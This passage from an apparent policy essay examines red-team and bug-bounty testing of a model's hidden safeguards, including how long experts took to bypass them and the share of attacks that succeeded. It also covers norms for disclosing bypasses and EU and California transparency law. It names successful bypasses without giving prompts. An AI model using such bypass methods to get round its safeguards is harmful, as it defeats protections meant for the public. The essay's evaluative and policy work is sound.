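| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One browser exploit; other methods worked on simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No bypass for a ransomware task |

AISI's staff seem to have got further in a few hours than the public did in 1,000 hours. But the two groups had different goals. AISI counted answers to single questions, while bounty participants had to make the model complete a whole task, so the comparison doesn't show that AISI's privileged access made the difference. AISI also warned against treating its testing time as a measure of how robust the safeguards were, because it had only a short period to adapt its methods to long tasks.

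Bounty participants worked under restrictions that a real attacker might avoid. They couldn't use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated tester had neither restriction. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and could have had legitimate purposes.

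The private bounty's lack of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 2,000 submissions had been independent attempts, zero successes would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.15%. Another partner tried 30 published bypasses and got no harmful answers, but none of those attacks was adaptive.

Trajectory Labs had a method that worked against an earlier version of the safeguards, and it needed five days to make that method work against the version Anthropic released. This gives a rough idea of how long an update can delay an attacker. Anthropic can get that kind of delay without hiding anything from users.

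Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. AISI's early success doesn't clearly refute this, since its staff hadn't reliably completed a long attack by the time of their report. But Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI's tests were still running, and published the findings in its own document. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company controls what testers see, how long they have and whether their results delay a release.

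After Amazon's bypass, Anthropic added a classifier, which CAISI assessed favourably. Anthropic reported that verdict without giving figures or describing the method. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes Anthropic as saying it trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government. CAISI is part of that government, so its test is useful but not fully independent. A short public report giving the number of attempts, the testers' access and the share of attacks blocked would make the verdict easier to assess without helping attackers much.

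Even excellent tests of this kind don't address most of the harm to users, because AISI looks for harmful requests that get through. The institutes could also look for harmless requests that are blocked, such as a biologist's. If a tester sent 3,000 varied harmless requests through a private filter and it blocked none, the true false positive rate for such requests would probably be below 0.1%. The company could publish that figure and keep the filter's boundary secret. The biologist would still have no way to appeal, but outsiders would know how common such mistakes were.

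### Bounties and the disclosure of bypasses

Bug bounties bring in people that a government institute would not hire. They work best when participants know what they are attacking. If a hidden filter blocks a method that gets past the public filter, participants may give up on it, and the company then doesn't learn about that gap. The company could avoid this by switching the hidden filter off for the bounty and testing successful bypasses against it afterwards.

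A filter that is hard to beat discourages testers who are paid only if they succeed. When nobody succeeded in the private competition on Fable 5, Anthropic continued it with hourly pay. Hourly pay makes sense because a competent tester's failed attempt is also useful evidence. A company that reports only the number of submissions can't show whether the filter was strong or the participants lost interest.

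In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), written with AISI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supports adapting the software industry's disclosure programmes to AI safeguards, with a clear scope and an easy way to report and reproduce a bypass. It also warns that a programme creates work for the company and can't make up for poor basic security. A company that launches a bounty before it has enough staff to read the reports may leave serious ones unanswered.

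Researchers who find software flaws often give the developer time to fix them before publishing, and the same practice suits filter bypasses. But if the technique also works on a competitor's model, publishing it may still be unsafe after one company has fixed it. Researchers then have to choose between telling several companies, which makes a leak more likely, and staying silent about a weakness that other defenders could learn from. Publishing a general description of the weakness without the working prompts is often a reasonable compromise.

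If the private layer works by closing accounts after a delay, the company should tell registered testers that this can happen and give them exempt accounts. Otherwise testers may lose access before they finish their reports.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving users a right to see a filter's decision. If a hosting service restricts a user's content, suspends all or part of its service to the user or closes their account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must explain the facts behind the decision, the rule that applied, whether automated tools were used and how the user can challenge the outcome.

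The Act doesn't mention chatbots. It defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot company stores conversations, but the answer it withholds is its own text, so it could argue that Article 17 doesn't cover a blocked or weakened answer. A user could reply that the prompt is their content, and that switching to a weaker model because of it suspends part of the service.

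An account closure fits the article better, if a regulator or court treats the chatbot as a hosting service. A company could then find it hard to close accounts for probing the filter without giving a reason. It wouldn't have to publish the filter's weights or threshold, but it would have to reveal more about the decision than it could while keeping the filter strictly secret.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is mainly about regulators and outside evaluators. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories with the most capable models report to the EU's AI Office on risks and safeguards. They also publish a summary if the public needs the information to assess or reduce those risks. They may omit details from the summary that would make a safeguard less effective or reveal sensitive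 commercial information.

A company can therefore describe a private layer to the regulator and keep its details out of the public summary. Under the code, signatories should also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Models no riskier than others already considered safe are exempt. This goes further than an invitation the company can withdraw at any time, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why an answer was poor.

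California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must include any general restrictions on the model's use. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Section 22757.12 of the law allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of information it removed and why. For a private layer, the company might state in the published document that it has withheld details of an additional safeguard because they would help attackers, so the public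 would know that the layer exists. Because those same concerns limit the duty to describe redactions, a company could argue that even this statement gives away too much.

Anthropic disclosed more about Fable 5's hidden safeguard than such a sentence contains, but users still objected because nobody told them when the safeguard had weakened their answers. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code gives them a right to that notice.
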